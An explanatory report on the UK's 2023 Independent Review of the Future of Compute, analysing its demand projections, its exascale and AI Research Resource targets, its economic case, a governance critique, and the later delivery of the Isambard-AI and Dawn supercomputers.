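# The UK's 2023 Independent Review of the Future of Compute and its targets

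## How far behind did the review find the UK, and what growth did it expect?

The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) is a report by five outside experts on the large-scale computing available to British researchers and businesses. "Compute" here means processing power, memory, storage and networking assembled for tasks that everyday computers can't handle. The report, published on 6 March 2023, made ten recommendations, including a national AI computing resource of at least 3,000 specialised chips and, by 2026, a supercomputer about fifty times as fast as the country's best public machine at the time. Both proposals rested on the panel's finding that the UK had fallen behind comparable countries and its expectation that demand would keep growing. The finding is well supported, but the expected growth is harder to state precisely because the report's growth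 figures measure different things and some contradict each other.

### Who asked for the review, and for what

Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, launched the review on 13 June 2022. According to the UK government's *Chancellor launches review of UK’s advanced computing at London Tech Week*, the reviewers were to assess the country's compute needs over the next decade and find cost-effective ways to give researchers and industry internationally competitive access. They were also to say what part compute should play in the Integrated Review, the government's strategy for security and foreign policy, and in its ambition to make the UK a "science superpower". In the same announcement, the government said that British capability was already falling behind the needs of the technology sector.

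Zoubin Ghahramani, a machine-learning researcher who was both a professor at Cambridge and a vice president of research at Google, led the review. According to the UK government's *Independent expert panel appointed for Future of Compute Review*, four panellists joined in September 2022: Anne Trefethen, professor of scientific computing at Oxford; Graham Spittle, dean of innovation at Edinburgh and formerly of IBM; Shaheen Sayed of the consultancy Accenture; and Sue Daley of the trade body techUK. They could build on the UK government (2021) report on large-scale computing from the Government Office for Science, whose main recommendation was a team inside government responsible for the subject.

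### Flops, accelerators and precision

Engineers rate large computers by how many floating-point operations, or "flops", they perform each second. A flop is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A leading smartphone in 2023 performed about 10^12 a second. A petaflop is a speed of 10^15 operations a second, and an exaflop is 10^18, or 1,000 petaflops. An exascale machine reaches at least one exaflop.

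Traditional supercomputers did their calculations on general-purpose processors (CPUs). AI work runs mostly on accelerators, which are specialised chips that carry out many simple operations in parallel. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs). According to the UK government's review, accelerators are orders of magnitude faster and more energy-efficient than CPUs for AI tasks. A country can therefore have a fair amount of conventional supercomputing but very little that AI researchers can use.

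Machines are hard to compare because their speed depends on the precision of the calculation. A climate simulation repeats its calculations over a huge number of steps, and small rounding errors can build up, so scientists usually store each number in 64 bits, enough for about sixteen significant digits. Neural networks tolerate much cruder rounding, and their developers commonly use 16 bits or fewer. A chip designed for these shorter numbers processes far more of them each second, which makes the same machine much faster for AI than for simulation.

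The Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, measures speed in high-precision arithmetic. Each machine runs the Linpack test, which involves solving a very large system of linear equations, and the best speed it sustains is its Rmax. The Italian system Leonardo had an Rmax of 175 petaflops in November 2022. The review also credits Leonardo with 10 exaflops of AI performance, 57 times as much. Across its roughly 14,000 GPUs, that is about 12 teraflops (trillions of operations a second) per GPU on Linpack and about 700 for AI. Precision explains only part of the difference, since Rmax is a measured result and suppliers usually quote AI speeds as a theoretical peak. Leonardo is well short of exascale by the usual convention, which is based on high-precision arithmetic. Comparing its AI figure with the 1.1 exaflops Rmax of the American machine Frontier, then the fastest in the world,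 would wrongly suggest that Leonardo was about nine times as fast.

### The position in November 2022

The UK held 1.3% of world capacity on the Top500 measure and ranked 10th among countries. It had no machine in the top 25. ARCHER2, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh and the country's most powerful public system, ranked 28th, down six places within the year.

| Location | System | Rmax (petaflops) | Top500 rank |
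|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Frontier | 1,102 | 1 |
| Japan | Fugaku | 442 | 2 |
| Finland (EU programme) | LUMI | 309 | 3 |
| Italy (EU programme) | Leonardo | 175 | 4 |
| United States | Summit | 149 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | ARCHER2 | 20 | 28 |

The panel calculated that Frontier was 56 times as powerful as ARCHER2. The UK had also lost ground since 2005, when it and Japan were peers and only the United States was ahead of them. By 2022 Japan had a single machine more than twenty times as fast as ARCHER2.

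The UK's existing machines had little spare capacity. ARCHER2 had averaged 88% use since its launch in January 2021. Baskerville, a GPU cluster in Birmingham, averaged 82% in 2022 and peaked at 96%. CSD3 in Cambridge had allocated all its time six months ahead, and JADE, a GPU system popular with AI researchers, had reached its 80% target. According to the review, anything over 80% is close to the practical maximum, because jobs rarely fit together neatly enough to occupy every part of a machine. DiRAC, a facility for theoretical physics, was "120% oversubscribed", which could mean that requests came to either 1.2 or 2.2 times its capacity.

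This evidence came from the facilities' directors, who had an interest in expansion. Most academic users also pay nothing at the point of use, so heavy use does not necessarily show how much they value each extra hour. Still, the reports are consistent across very different machines, and a scheme run by the innovation agency Digital Catapult, which gave start-ups computing time and advice, could have supported ten times as many teams if it had had the capacity.

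In a footnote, the panel counted 984 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, then the standard high-end AI chip, that British researchers could use: 456 at DiRAC's Tursa system, 320 in the Wilkes3 section of CSD3 and 208 at Baskerville. JADE had another 504 chips of the previous generation. Planned additions of 256 at Tursa and 90 at the Hartree Centre, a facility that serves industry, would have brought the A100 total to 1,330 by 2025. Leonardo alone had about fourteen times the British total in 2022. The American public system Perlmutter had 6,000, and Meta was using 21,400.

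In one case the review describes, scientists from Imperial College London and the AI company DeepMind trained neural networks to approximate the equation that governs how electrons behave in molecules. They needed 850,000 GPU-hours and got them on a German supercomputer, because no British public facility could supply them. The job would have occupied all 984 A100s for 36 days.

### What a Top500 share leaves out

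The UK government's review describes the 1.3% as a share of "global compute capacity", which is too broad because the Top500 covers only machines whose owners submit a Linpack result. Many commercial cloud regions and private AI clusters are not on the list, and the panel reported that almost all businesses working with AI used commercial cloud. A British company could rent thousands of GPUs, in the UK or abroad, without changing the national share.

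The UK does better on a broader measure. In the evidence annex to its 2025 plan for public computing, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) put the UK's share of world data-centre capacity at 3% in 2024. DSIT (2025) measured capacity in electrical power and included buildings that host websites and company databases, so the 3%, like the 1.3%, is not a measure of research computing. The 3% does show that the UK was weaker in listed supercomputers than in computing generally.

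British scientists could also work on machines abroad, using LUMI and Leonardo through the EU's supercomputing programme and bidding for time on Frontier. One researcher told the panel that EU facilities had given them six times as many GPU-hours as they could get in the UK. The panel expected this access to shrink because it thought many of the existing EU systems would close by 2027 and the UK would have no right to use their successors.

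In one respect, the UK's 1.3% share overstates the computing available to most researchers, because it counts every listed machine in the country, including those they can't use. The Met Office and the Atomic Weapons Establishment, for example, run large systems but offer outsiders little or no time on them. The 1.3% is a fair indicator of decline in one kind of computing, but the count of 984 GPUs is better evidence on AI because it covers a specific chip that a specific group of people could use. A single Italian machine had fourteen times as many, and no reasonable adjustment to the UK count would close that gap.

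### The growth that the panel expected

The review's only projection of total UK demand came from internal DSIT analysis. It estimated that demand in 2032 would be up to 2.7 times the 2022 level for high-performance computing, the kind that supercomputers provide, and up to 1.8 times for cloud computing. That is growth of up to about 10% and 6% a year, respectively. The panel acknowledged that these two categories gave an incomplete picture of the market but said they were the best information available.

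These rates are modest for a report that urged immediate action. The panel does not state what unit DSIT used to measure demand. It also quotes a forecast, with data from the market-research firm Hyperion, that the UK high-performance computing market would grow by up to 11% a year over five years. Over ten years, 11% annual growth gives a multiple of 2.8, close enough to DSIT's 2.7 to suggest that DSIT may also have measured spending. If so, the amount of computation would grow much faster than 10% a year, because each pound buys more computation as chips improve.

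UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that funds most national research computing, had asked for far more. In its science case, UKRI called for UK computing power to rise by a factor of 10 to 100 to meet immediate scientific goals. For ARCHER2, that would mean an increase to between 200 petaflops and 2 exaflops. The two estimates are compatible, since UKRI was describing how much computing power scientists could put to good use, while DSIT was projecting a market. But the market projection supported gradual expansion, while meeting the science case would have required something close to an exascale machine at once.

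The review's growth figures for AI are much larger, and they are inconsistent. The introduction states that the compute requirements of the largest machine-learning models grew by a factor of 10 billion in ten years, but the first chapter gives the same factor for the period since 2010, about twelve years. In three separate passages, the review gives the doubling time as 3–4 months, 5–6 months and six months.

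The 10-billion figure is consistent with the fastest of the quoted rates but is nearly 10,000 times what the slowest would produce in ten years. Growth of 10 billion times takes about 33 doublings, since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion. Compute would have to double every 3.6 months to grow that much in ten years, or every 4.3 months to do so in twelve. Doubling every five months gives 24 doublings in a decade, for growth of about 17 million times, while doubling every six months gives only 20, for growth of about 1 million times.

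The dates of the underlying studies explain part of the discrepancy. The 3–4 month doubling time comes from a 2018 OpenAI analysis of the years from 2012, but the panel presented it as the current rate. The slower figures come from later research. The choice of starting point probably also matters. A ratio between the largest models of two different years depends heavily on which two models the analyst picks, and some of the neural networks of 2010 were tiny. A doubling time fitted to many models depends less on any one of them, so the six-month rate is more reliable than the 10 billion figure.

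Even that rate means a fourfold increase every year, while the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer, which rose 626-fold from 2010, doubled about every 15 or 16 months. So the panel was right, on any of its figures, that AI's demand for compute was growing faster than conventional supercomputing. But it did not show how that growth would affect British demand. The doubling times describe the world's largest single training runs, nearly all of them at a few companies, and a national research system does not have to grow in proportion to those.

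### Later forecasts

DSIT commissioned a fuller model from the consultancy McKinsey and published the results alongside its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025). McKinsey measured demand in gigawatts (GW) of power drawn by computing hardware. Its low, medium and high scenarios have demand growing from 1.8 GW in 2024 to 7.4, 9.6 and 13.6 GW in 2035, a rise of 14% to 20% a year. In the medium scenario, demand for AI rises 27% a year and demand for traditional computing rises 6%, the same rate the review gave for cloud. In effect, the newer model keeps roughly the earlier growth rate for traditional computing and adds a large AI component, which the 2023 projection barely included.

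McKinsey built that component from several estimates. For business use, it estimated each industry's spending on generative AI and converted the money into power. For consumers, it forecast how many times a day a person would use a chatbot and multiplied by the computing each exchange requires. Most figures after 2030 are extrapolations. The result is largely a forecast of inference, which means running finished models for users. Inference rises from 16% of UK compute demand in 2023 to between 57% and 71% in 2035. The 2023 panel was mainly concerned with researchers who needed to train models. In McKinsey's medium scenario, the whole public sector accounts for only 0.3 GW of AI demand in 2035, against 6.9 GW for private firms, so the headline totals are little help in deciding how large a public research facility should be.

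DSIT's rule of thumb is that 1 GW can run about 1 million high-end GPUs. This assumes each chip uses 1,000 watts and nothing else uses power. Growth in gigawatts understates growth in computing capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt.

The same annex's estimate of carbon emissions shows how far a forecast of this kind can go wrong. In July 2025, DSIT (2025) put emissions from AI computing at between 0.025 and 0.142 million tonnes of CO2 by 2035. Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be 'hundreds of times' higher* pointed out that the upper figure implied running 11.2 GW of AI hardware on electricity that emitted less than 2 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, when the government's aim for the grid was 50 grams by 2030. In April 2026, the department replaced the estimate with 34 to 123 million tonnes, or 0.9% to 3.4% of projected UK emissions. The correction notice in DSIT's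 *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026) attributes the change to "new analysis" and routine review.

Bambridge (2026) reported in *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold* that the old figure was for 2035 alone, while the new one is a total for 2025 to 2035. Dividing 123 by 0.142 to get 866 therefore exaggerates the revision. The new total averages about 12 million tonnes a year, some 87 times the old figure. The revised annex also puts annual water consumption by AI computing in 2035 at 0.1–0.5 trillion cubic metres, and the upper end is more than the rain that falls on the UK in a year. The same range in litres would be plausible. The department left McKinsey's demand scenarios unchanged, and neither slip directly affects them, but both are a reason to check any number in the document before relying on it.

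The most recent estimate of UK demand for AI compute comes from a "bottom-up demand analysis", for which DSIT paid the consultancy Technopolis £162,290. The work was to run from December 2025 to March 2026 (DSIT, 2025). The user survey behind it, Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, gives the aim as quantifying demand up to 2035. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the resulting report in 2026. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) gives the report's central figures as 33–40 billion GPU-hours a year at present and 1.1 trillion by 2031, measured against NVIDIA's H100 chip.

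| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Growth | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing, in the review | UK demand, unit not stated | 2022–2032 | up to 2.7 times | 10% |
| Cloud, in the review | UK demand, unit not stated | 2022–2032 | up to 1.8 times | 6% |
| Largest AI models, in the review | Operations to train one model, worldwide | A decade of six-month doublings | 1 million times | 300% |
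| McKinsey, for DSIT | Power drawn by hardware, all UK computing | 2024–2035 | 4 to 7.6 times | 14–20% |
| Technopolis, as Salmon reports it | GPU-hours for AI | 2026–2031 | 28 to 33 times | about 100% |

Supplying 33–40 billion GPU-hours in a year would take 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s running for all 8,760 hours. By DSIT's rule of thumb, they would draw about 4 GW, but McKinsey's medium scenario puts all UK computing, including AI, at 2.9 GW in 2026. The two figures might be compatible if Technopolis counted work done on machines overseas, or work that users would like to do but cannot. The 2031 figure is much harder to reconcile with McKinsey's scenario, because it implies about 126 million GPUs drawing 126 GW, compared with 7.2 GW in the scenario for that year.

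Salmon's article also includes Technopolis's estimate that national facilities meet around 15% of current UK demand for advanced compute. Fifteen per cent of 33–40 billion GPU-hours would occupy roughly 570,000 to 680,000 H100s. Yet DSIT puts the two national AI supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, at less than 0.01 GW combined, enough for fewer than 10,000 such chips. The 15% and the billions of hours therefore cannot describe the same quantity. The percentage may reflect the survey's respondents, who, as Technopolis acknowledges, probably included disproportionately many users of national facilities. Salmon does not say what the hours cover, and without a definition that reconciles them with the UK's existing hardware, they are not a sound basis for deciding how many GPUs the country should buy.

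## What did the review recommend, and why those numbers?

Only two of the panel's ten recommendations specify how much hardware to buy. One is for an exascale computer, and the other is for an AI Research Resource (AIRR), a national pool of accelerators for AI researchers and companies. The panel based both quantities mainly on comparisons with machines in other countries, along with its own judgement of what British users needed and could use, rather than calculating them from its projections of demand.

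### The ten recommendations

The panel grouped its recommendations under three aims. To realise the growth potential of compute, it wanted the government to publish a ten-year vision and a roadmap (recommendation 1), set up a national coordinating body (2) and encourage wider use, especially by small businesses (3). To build better facilities, it wanted the government to invest in exascale (4), make it easier to move work between public machines and commercial cloud (5), create the AIRR (6) and limit the environmental impact of new systems (7). To support the people who use and run the machines, it wanted the government to fund skills (8), promote security guidance (9) and work with international partners (10).

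| Date | Target | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 accelerators | 6 |
| 2023 | Ten-year strategic vision | 1 |
| 2023 | Launch of exascale phase 1 (at least 250 petaflops) | 4 |
| Spring 2024 | Roadmap for carrying out the vision | 1 |
| 2024 | National coordinating body | 2 |
| 2025 | Project to connect public systems and cloud services | 5 |
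| 2026 | Full exascale (at least one exaflop) | 4 |
| 2033 | Refreshed vision | 1 |

The panel warned against adopting only some of its recommendations. New hardware alone would not fix the lack of skills, which users had told the panel was their biggest obstacle. The panel found that research software engineers, who adapt scientific programs to large machines, were leaving universities because of low pay and short contracts.

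The date for the AIRR was less than six months after the report came out, too soon to buy and install a large computer. The panel therefore suggested that the government rent commercial cloud capacity to meet the most urgent demand, and use the experience to plan a permanent system. Renting could only be temporary, because researchers had told the panel that cloud services were too expensive at scale and sometimes lacked the fast links between chips that large training runs need.

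### Why exascale in two phases

Recommendation 4 would have taken the UK from ARCHER2's 20 petaflops to an exaflop in two phases. In phase 1, the government would "immediately" provide at least 250 petaflops, about 12 times ARCHER2's speed and enough for fourth place on the November 2022 Top500. In phase 2, it would add compatible hardware to reach at least one exaflop, no later than 2026 and within two years of phase 1. The recommendation does not specify precision, but the panel's comparisons with Frontier and ARCHER2 use Rmax, so the panel evidently meant high-precision arithmetic, not AI exaflops.

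One reason for splitting the purchase was that British software was not ready. ARCHER2 consists of 5,860 linked computers, each with two CPUs and no accelerators such as GPUs. Frontier and similar machines get most of their speed from GPUs, and engineers must reorganise a CPU program's calculations to run in parallel before it can use them. The panel expected that many UK codes would need re-engineering or rebuilding. Large computers last only five to seven years, so much of a full exascale machine's useful life could have passed before the software was ready. A smaller machine of the same design would let scientists adapt their programs first.

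The panel also wanted to limit the risk of adopting new technology early. Frontier had cost about $600 million, and Jupiter, the EU's first exascale system, had a budget of €500 million. The panel thought some technical risk would remain even if exascale was no longer cutting-edge by the time the UK had it. With two phases, the government could learn from the first before installing the rest. The two-year limit was meant to keep the two sets of hardware compatible, but this condition would probably have tied the second purchase to the first supplier.

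The timetable was urgent because facility directors expected ARCHER2 to close in 2025, and no one had committed public money to a successor. Suppliers told the panel that an exascale system would take around 18 months from contract to operation, so a replacement of that size needed a signed contract by mid-2024 to be running by the end of 2025. UKRI's unfunded strategy had been to deploy an exascale system by 2025, so the panel's 2026 deadline was already a year later than UKRI's target.

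The plan's dates don't quite fit together if phase 1 was meant to be running in 2023, because the two-year limit would then have put phase 2 in 2025. The timetable works if "launch" in 2023 means the start of procurement, with the first machine arriving in 2024 or later.

The case for the second phase is weaker than the case for the first. According to the review, most businesses that use compute do not need the most capable systems, and established users need up to 150 petaflops. Only the "pioneers", a small proportion of users, need an exaflop. One pioneer, Rolls-Royce, was working with several universities to simulate an entire jet engine in operation. The model would have a trillion cells, and the expected savings were tens of millions of pounds per engine programme. Projects like this can be valuable enough to justify a machine that few people use at full scale, but the panel did not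 estimate how many such projects there were.

### Why 3,000 accelerators

The panel based the AIRR target on the existing supply to British academics, investment by competing countries, and the resources needed for both a growing research community and large training runs. It published no formula. The 3,000 new accelerators it asked for were about three times the 984 A100s that researchers already had, and would have brought the total to about four times that number.

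The review justified the scale by comparing it with what was used to train two language models. French researchers had trained BLOOM on 384 A100s over four months, or about 1.1 million GPU-hours (384 chips × 24 hours × 122 days). Three thousand similar chips could do the same work in just under 16 days. Chinese academics and a start-up had trained GLM-130B on 768 A100s in a little over two months. This was twice as many chips for about half as long, so the two models took roughly the same amount of computation.

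| Pool of accelerators | Number | Days for a BLOOM-sized run |
|---|---|---|
| Used for BLOOM itself | 384 | 122 |
| Available to UK researchers in 2022 | 984 | 48 |
| The panel's target | 3,000 | 16 |
| Leonardo, Italy | 14,000 | 3.3 |
| Used by Meta in 2022 | 21,400 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic's suggestion for the US public sector | 100,000 | 0.5 |

These times would apply if every chip performed like an A100 and the work divided perfectly among them. In practice, large pools lose some time to communication between chips.

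The AIRR would also have had to run much smaller jobs, because the panel wanted it to offer exploratory computing to every AI researcher in the country. At 80% use, 3,000 chips supply 21 million GPU-hours a year. If half of that went to large projects, the AIRR could support about nine BLOOM-sized runs a year. Without the AIRR, British academics would have needed every A100 available to them for seven weeks to do just one.

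The review's target would not have put UK researchers level with the leading companies. The panel argued that these researchers had to work "at the frontier" of AI, yet it recommended only a seventh as many GPUs as Meta was already using. Anthropic had suggested that the American public sector would need about 100,000 top-end GPUs to compete with private laboratories. The British economy is about an eighth the size of the American one, so the equivalent would be around 12,000. Even this may be too low, since a training run needs the same number of chips in a small country as in a large one.

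The target makes more sense as a first instalment, because Ghahramani's covering letter asked for more AI capacity immediately and further capacity as part of the exascale system. A 250-petaflop machine with Leonardo's design would have about 20,000 GPUs, nearly seven times as many as the AIRR. Newer chips would reduce that number, and simulations would take up much of the machine's time. Still, most of the new public capacity for AI would probably have come from the exascale programme. When the government withdrew exascale funding in 2024, the plan came to depend more on the 3,000 chips than the panel had intended.

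A chip count is also a poor measure of computing power. The panel asked for "top-spec" accelerators without naming a model, so a machine built from the A100's successors would meet the target with far more capacity than the BLOOM comparison implies.

### The economic case

The panel did not estimate the cost of its recommendations. The costs of Frontier and Jupiter give some idea of what an exascale system might cost, but there is no estimate for the AIRR, the skills programmes or the package as a whole. Without a cost, the panel could not calculate a benefit-cost ratio (the expected benefit for each pound spent), so it cited ratios for three earlier investments.

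The highest estimated return came from supercomputing funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. It was expected to cost £466 million and bring benefits of £3 billion to £9.1 billion, a ratio of 6.5 to 19.5. The panel added that spillover benefits to the rest of the economy might be worth £5.8 billion, a figure that, according to a footnote, comes from an approximate comparison with investment in roads. The £5.8 billion may already be counted in the 6.5–19.5 range, because elsewhere the review describes that range as including spillovers. If so, the road comparison could account for most of the gap between the bottom and top of the range.

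The Met Office's supercomputer had a benefit-cost ratio of 9, based on a £1.2 billion investment and £13.74 billion of expected social value. Those figures alone give 11.5, but the footnote appears to mean that the cost was raised by 25% to allow for optimism, which brings the ratio down to about 9. This is the most careful of the three estimates, but the government can infer little from it about the return on training experimental AI models, because better weather forecasts have an unusually direct value to airlines, energy companies and emergency services.

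The third investment was Cambridge-1, a computer the chip company NVIDIA built for healthcare research. The review gives its ratio as 12.1, but the stated benefit of $825 million on a $100 million investment gives 8.25. Currency conversion does not explain the difference, since both amounts are in dollars. Cambridge-1 was also a private investment, so neither ratio measures a return on public money.

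All three are forecasts that accompanied decisions to invest, and none concerns a public AI facility open to all researchers. They support the claim that large computers can repay their cost several times over, but they don't show that 3,000 accelerators were better value than 1,000 or 10,000.

Later estimates are lower than most of the panel's examples. Salmon reports that a 2026 study by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade on the returns from the UK's AI compute investments has a central estimate of £6 for every £1 of public spending. He does not give the method, period or range. In December 2025, DSIT commissioned a £214,422.50 framework for quantifying the benefits of AI compute infrastructure, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement database. The 2026 study may have drawn on this work, but the contract notice does not mention the study.

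UKRI commissioned a study of ARCHER2 after five years of operation. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026) put the return at £8.30 per £1, with total benefits of more than £4.2 billion. According to the University of Edinburgh's *UK’s supercomputer delivers £8 to economy for every £1 spent* (2026), £3.7 billion of the benefits came from academic research and development. The costs were £100 million to build the machine and £400 million of research funding. The ratio therefore mostly measures the value of the research done on ARCHER2, some of which might have gone ahead on other machines.

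DSIT's *The value of public R&D* (2025) estimated that civil public research and development brings an average of £8 in net economic benefits per £1 over the long term. By that standard, ARCHER2's ratio of 8 was about typical and AI compute's ratio of 6 was somewhat below average. The methods may differ too much for a meaningful ranking, but the estimates give no reason to think that a pound spent on computers does more good than a pound spent on other research.

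### The criticism over AI governance

Five researchers criticised the review in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*: Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and Girish Sastry of OpenAI. They welcomed the AIRR, which several of them had supported in evidence to the panel, but objected that the panel had not addressed how to govern the use of large amounts of compute, especially for the most advanced AI.

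They argued that such systems develop abilities their makers can't predict, some of them harmful, and that compute is the easiest ingredient to oversee. Data, algorithms and talent are hard to count or contain, whereas AI hardware is concentrated in few places, easy to quantify and difficult to copy. A government could watch the small number of very large training runs and leave everyone else alone. They offered four ideas:

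1. Tiered access to the AIRR, under which users who wanted more compute would have to demonstrate responsible use or submit their systems to outside review.
2. A requirement for AI companies to report training runs above a very high threshold, perhaps starting with a voluntary pilot and later moving to licences.
3. "Know your customer" checks by compute providers on buyers of very large amounts, similar to the checks banks make to prevent money laundering.
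4. Academic access through the AIRR to models that private laboratories had already trained, so that researchers could examine them without training their own.

The panel had given the subject some attention. It wrote that compute-intensive AI posed "novel risks", and that the government "may wish to consider" ethics and safety oversight for research with both civilian and harmful uses. It suggested funding research into technical ways to monitor and verify the compute used to train and run advanced systems, which would help to enforce a reporting rule. It also proposed that public facilities host private companies' models for selected users under "structured access", which was close to the critics' fourth idea. GovAI had recommended structured access in its evidence as a way to prevent misuse while preserving safe use.

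But none of this became one of the ten recommendations, and Whittlestone and colleagues were right about that. Reporting rules and customer checks would have regulated private companies, which went well beyond a review of the country's computing needs. Leaving out tiered access is harder to defend, because the panel was designing the AIRR and discussed who should be able to use it. It proposed that any UK researcher should get individual accelerators and that larger projects should apply through regular calls, but it didn't suggest a safety review for the largest ones. Tiered access would still have reduced risk less than the reporting rule, because the biggest training runs were at companies with many times the AIRR's planned capacity.

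The AIRR's later access rules reflect economic aims more clearly than they reflect the critics' proposals. According to the UK government's guidance for applicants, every project must take place in the UK and aim to deliver benefits there. Neither condition concerns the risk of the work, although individual routes may have further checks. Access must also comply with subsidy law. One route, Rapid Access, lets small and medium-sized organisations develop AI products before they reach the market. The Gateway and Innovator routes are separate, and the government planned to add others for larger projects.

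Start-ups are now proposing those larger projects. In June 2026, the government-backed venture fund Sovereign AI announced that it would double the AIRR compute available to the start-ups it supports. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported more than 200 applications in three months for over 67 million GPU-hours, enough to run the panel's 3,000 accelerators non-stop for two and a half years. Some applicants are building frontier models and cybersecurity tools, which are candidates for the scrutiny that tiered access would have required.

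## Did Isambard-AI and Dawn deliver the AI Research Resource?

The government exceeded the panel's target for AI hardware but missed the deadline by about two years. Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge have 6,472 accelerators between them, more than twice the 3,000 that the panel wanted by summer 2023, but they were not both in full service until July 2025. Researchers soon used all the capacity of Isambard-AI, the larger machine, but it is harder to establish how much their work has benefited.

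### How the government chose and paid for the machines

The March 2023 Budget included £100 million for the AIRR. At the start of July, the government asked supercomputer operators whether any could house a large AI system within 12 months. The University of Bristol offered one with 3,000 GPUs, matching the panel's target. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) reports that DSIT first called the university on 18 August and, after a few weeks of talks, asked for the largest system that the site's 5-megawatt (MW) power supply could run. McIntosh-Smith recalls in *Building Isambard-AI* that officials asked, "If money was no object, what's your limit?"

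The government announced the award on 13 September, and in mid-October the university gave the contract to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). HPE and the chip supplier NVIDIA fitted 5,448 GPUs within the 5 MW available at the site. The size of Britain's main public AI machine therefore depended on one site's power supply rather than on an estimate of demand.

Cambridge developed Dawn with Intel, Dell and the UK Atomic Energy Authority. According to Intel, the partners went from concept to a Linpack run in less than six months and installed the machine in under four weeks. The government announced Dawn on 1 November 2023, the first day of its AI Safety Summit. UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* reported the new budget for the two machines. Dawn entered that month's Top500 at number 41, so its builders must have done most of the work before the announcement.

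McIntosh-Smith puts the cost of building Isambard-AI at £211 million, or over £300 million with five or six years of running costs. Press reports, including one by The Next Web (2025), usually give £225 million. Chips account for most of the building cost. At about £25,000 each, the price quoted in the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, its 5,448 chips would cost £136 million. The UK government expects to have invested about £350 million in Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030. Dawn's cost can't be worked out from that total because it is unclear how much of Isambard-AI's running costs it includes.

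### Why Bristol could build quickly

Bristol already had a site. The university was about to install Isambard 3, a conventional CPU machine, in a car park at the National Composites Centre, an engineering research centre on the edge of the city. The car park had enough power and network capacity, and planning permission on the surrounding science park took eight weeks, compared with at least six months in the city centre.

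The university also bought a modular data centre from HPE instead of constructing a conventional building. The factory-made units contain the computer racks, power equipment and cooling plant, and contractors could prepare the ground while HPE made them. Work on the concrete base began in late November 2023. Lorries delivered the first data centre on 11 March 2024, and workers assembled it in 24 hours. On 26 March, the team switched on the first 168 GPUs and repeated the tests HPE had run at the factory.

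The remaining 5,280 GPUs had to fit into about 550 square metres along with their transformers, chillers and pumps. HPE's cabinets hold 440 GPUs each, so twelve were enough, whereas an NVIDIA design of the time held only 32 per cabinet. The GPUs can be packed this densely because liquid flowing through plates attached to the chips carries the heat away. Liquid cooling also saves electricity, and the designers aimed for cooling and other overheads to use less than 10% as much electricity as the computers themselves.

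McIntosh-Smith and colleagues call Isambard-AI's installation the fastest of its kind, but they were writing in April 2024, when only 3% of the GPUs were in place. They expected the whole system to be running within 12 months of the contract, and it took 21. That was still quick for a public project. Salmon reports that London Economics, the consultancy that evaluated the AIRR for the government, called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable".

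### The machines against the target

| | Isambard-AI | Dawn |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | September 2023 | November 2023 |
| Early service | May 2024, on 168 chips | By July 2024, on about 400 chips |
| Full service | July 2025 | By July 2025 |
| Accelerators | 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 | 1,024 Intel Data Center GPU Max 1550 |
| Top500 speed, Rmax (petaflops) | 216.5 | 19.5 |
| Theoretical peak (petaflops) | 278.6 | 53.9 |
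| Top500 rank, November 2025 | 11 | 92 |
| Top500 rank, November 2026 | 15 | 117 |

Neither machine had opened by the end of summer 2023. Labmate Online's *Powerful supercomputer to advance AI research in UK* (2024) reported that Isambard-AI's first phase opened in May 2024. The junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that in July 2024 Dawn was still not open to the public, although early users could use around 400 of its accelerator chips (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). That month, a year after the deadline, the two machines together offered about 570 accelerators, less than a fifth of the target.

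The government also missed its own dates. UKRI had said Dawn would be fully operational by the end of 2023 and Isambard-AI in summer 2024. Dawn's builders completed the Linpack run for its Top500 entry at least eight months before the public could use the machine, so a Top500 entry is weak evidence of public access.

The panel had suggested renting cloud capacity in the meantime, but UKRI's announcement of the £300 million does not mention any. The delay mattered because, at the six-month doubling time the panel quoted, the compute used in the largest training runs would have grown sixteenfold in two years.

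Researchers had to wait, but they got better chips. UKRI said the two machines would increase the UK's AI supercomputing capacity at least thirtyfold, and McIntosh-Smith and colleagues give about the same figure for Isambard-AI alone. Isambard-AI has 5.5 times as many GPUs as the 984 A100s researchers had in 2022, so for a thirtyfold increase each new chip must be about 5.5 times as fast as an A100. But the new chips' AI rating is for 8-bit arithmetic, while the A100, which has no 8-bit floating-point mode, is rated on longer numbers. For a researcher who runs the same 16-bit program on both, the gain is large but well below thirtyfold.

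### Why 21 AI exaflops is not exascale

McIntosh-Smith and colleagues rate Isambard-AI at 21 exaflops for AI. TOP500 lists it at 216.5 petaflops on the Linpack test, less than a quarter of the one exaflop needed for exascale. The AI figure is 97 times the Linpack figure.

Most of the gap comes from numerical precision. Each chip's theoretical peak is about 4 petaflops with 8-bit numbers but only 0.055 petaflops with the 64-bit numbers that Linpack requires, a ratio of roughly 70. NVIDIA also doubles the 8-bit rating by assuming that the chip can skip half of the multiplications because they involve zeros, but many AI programs cannot take advantage of this.

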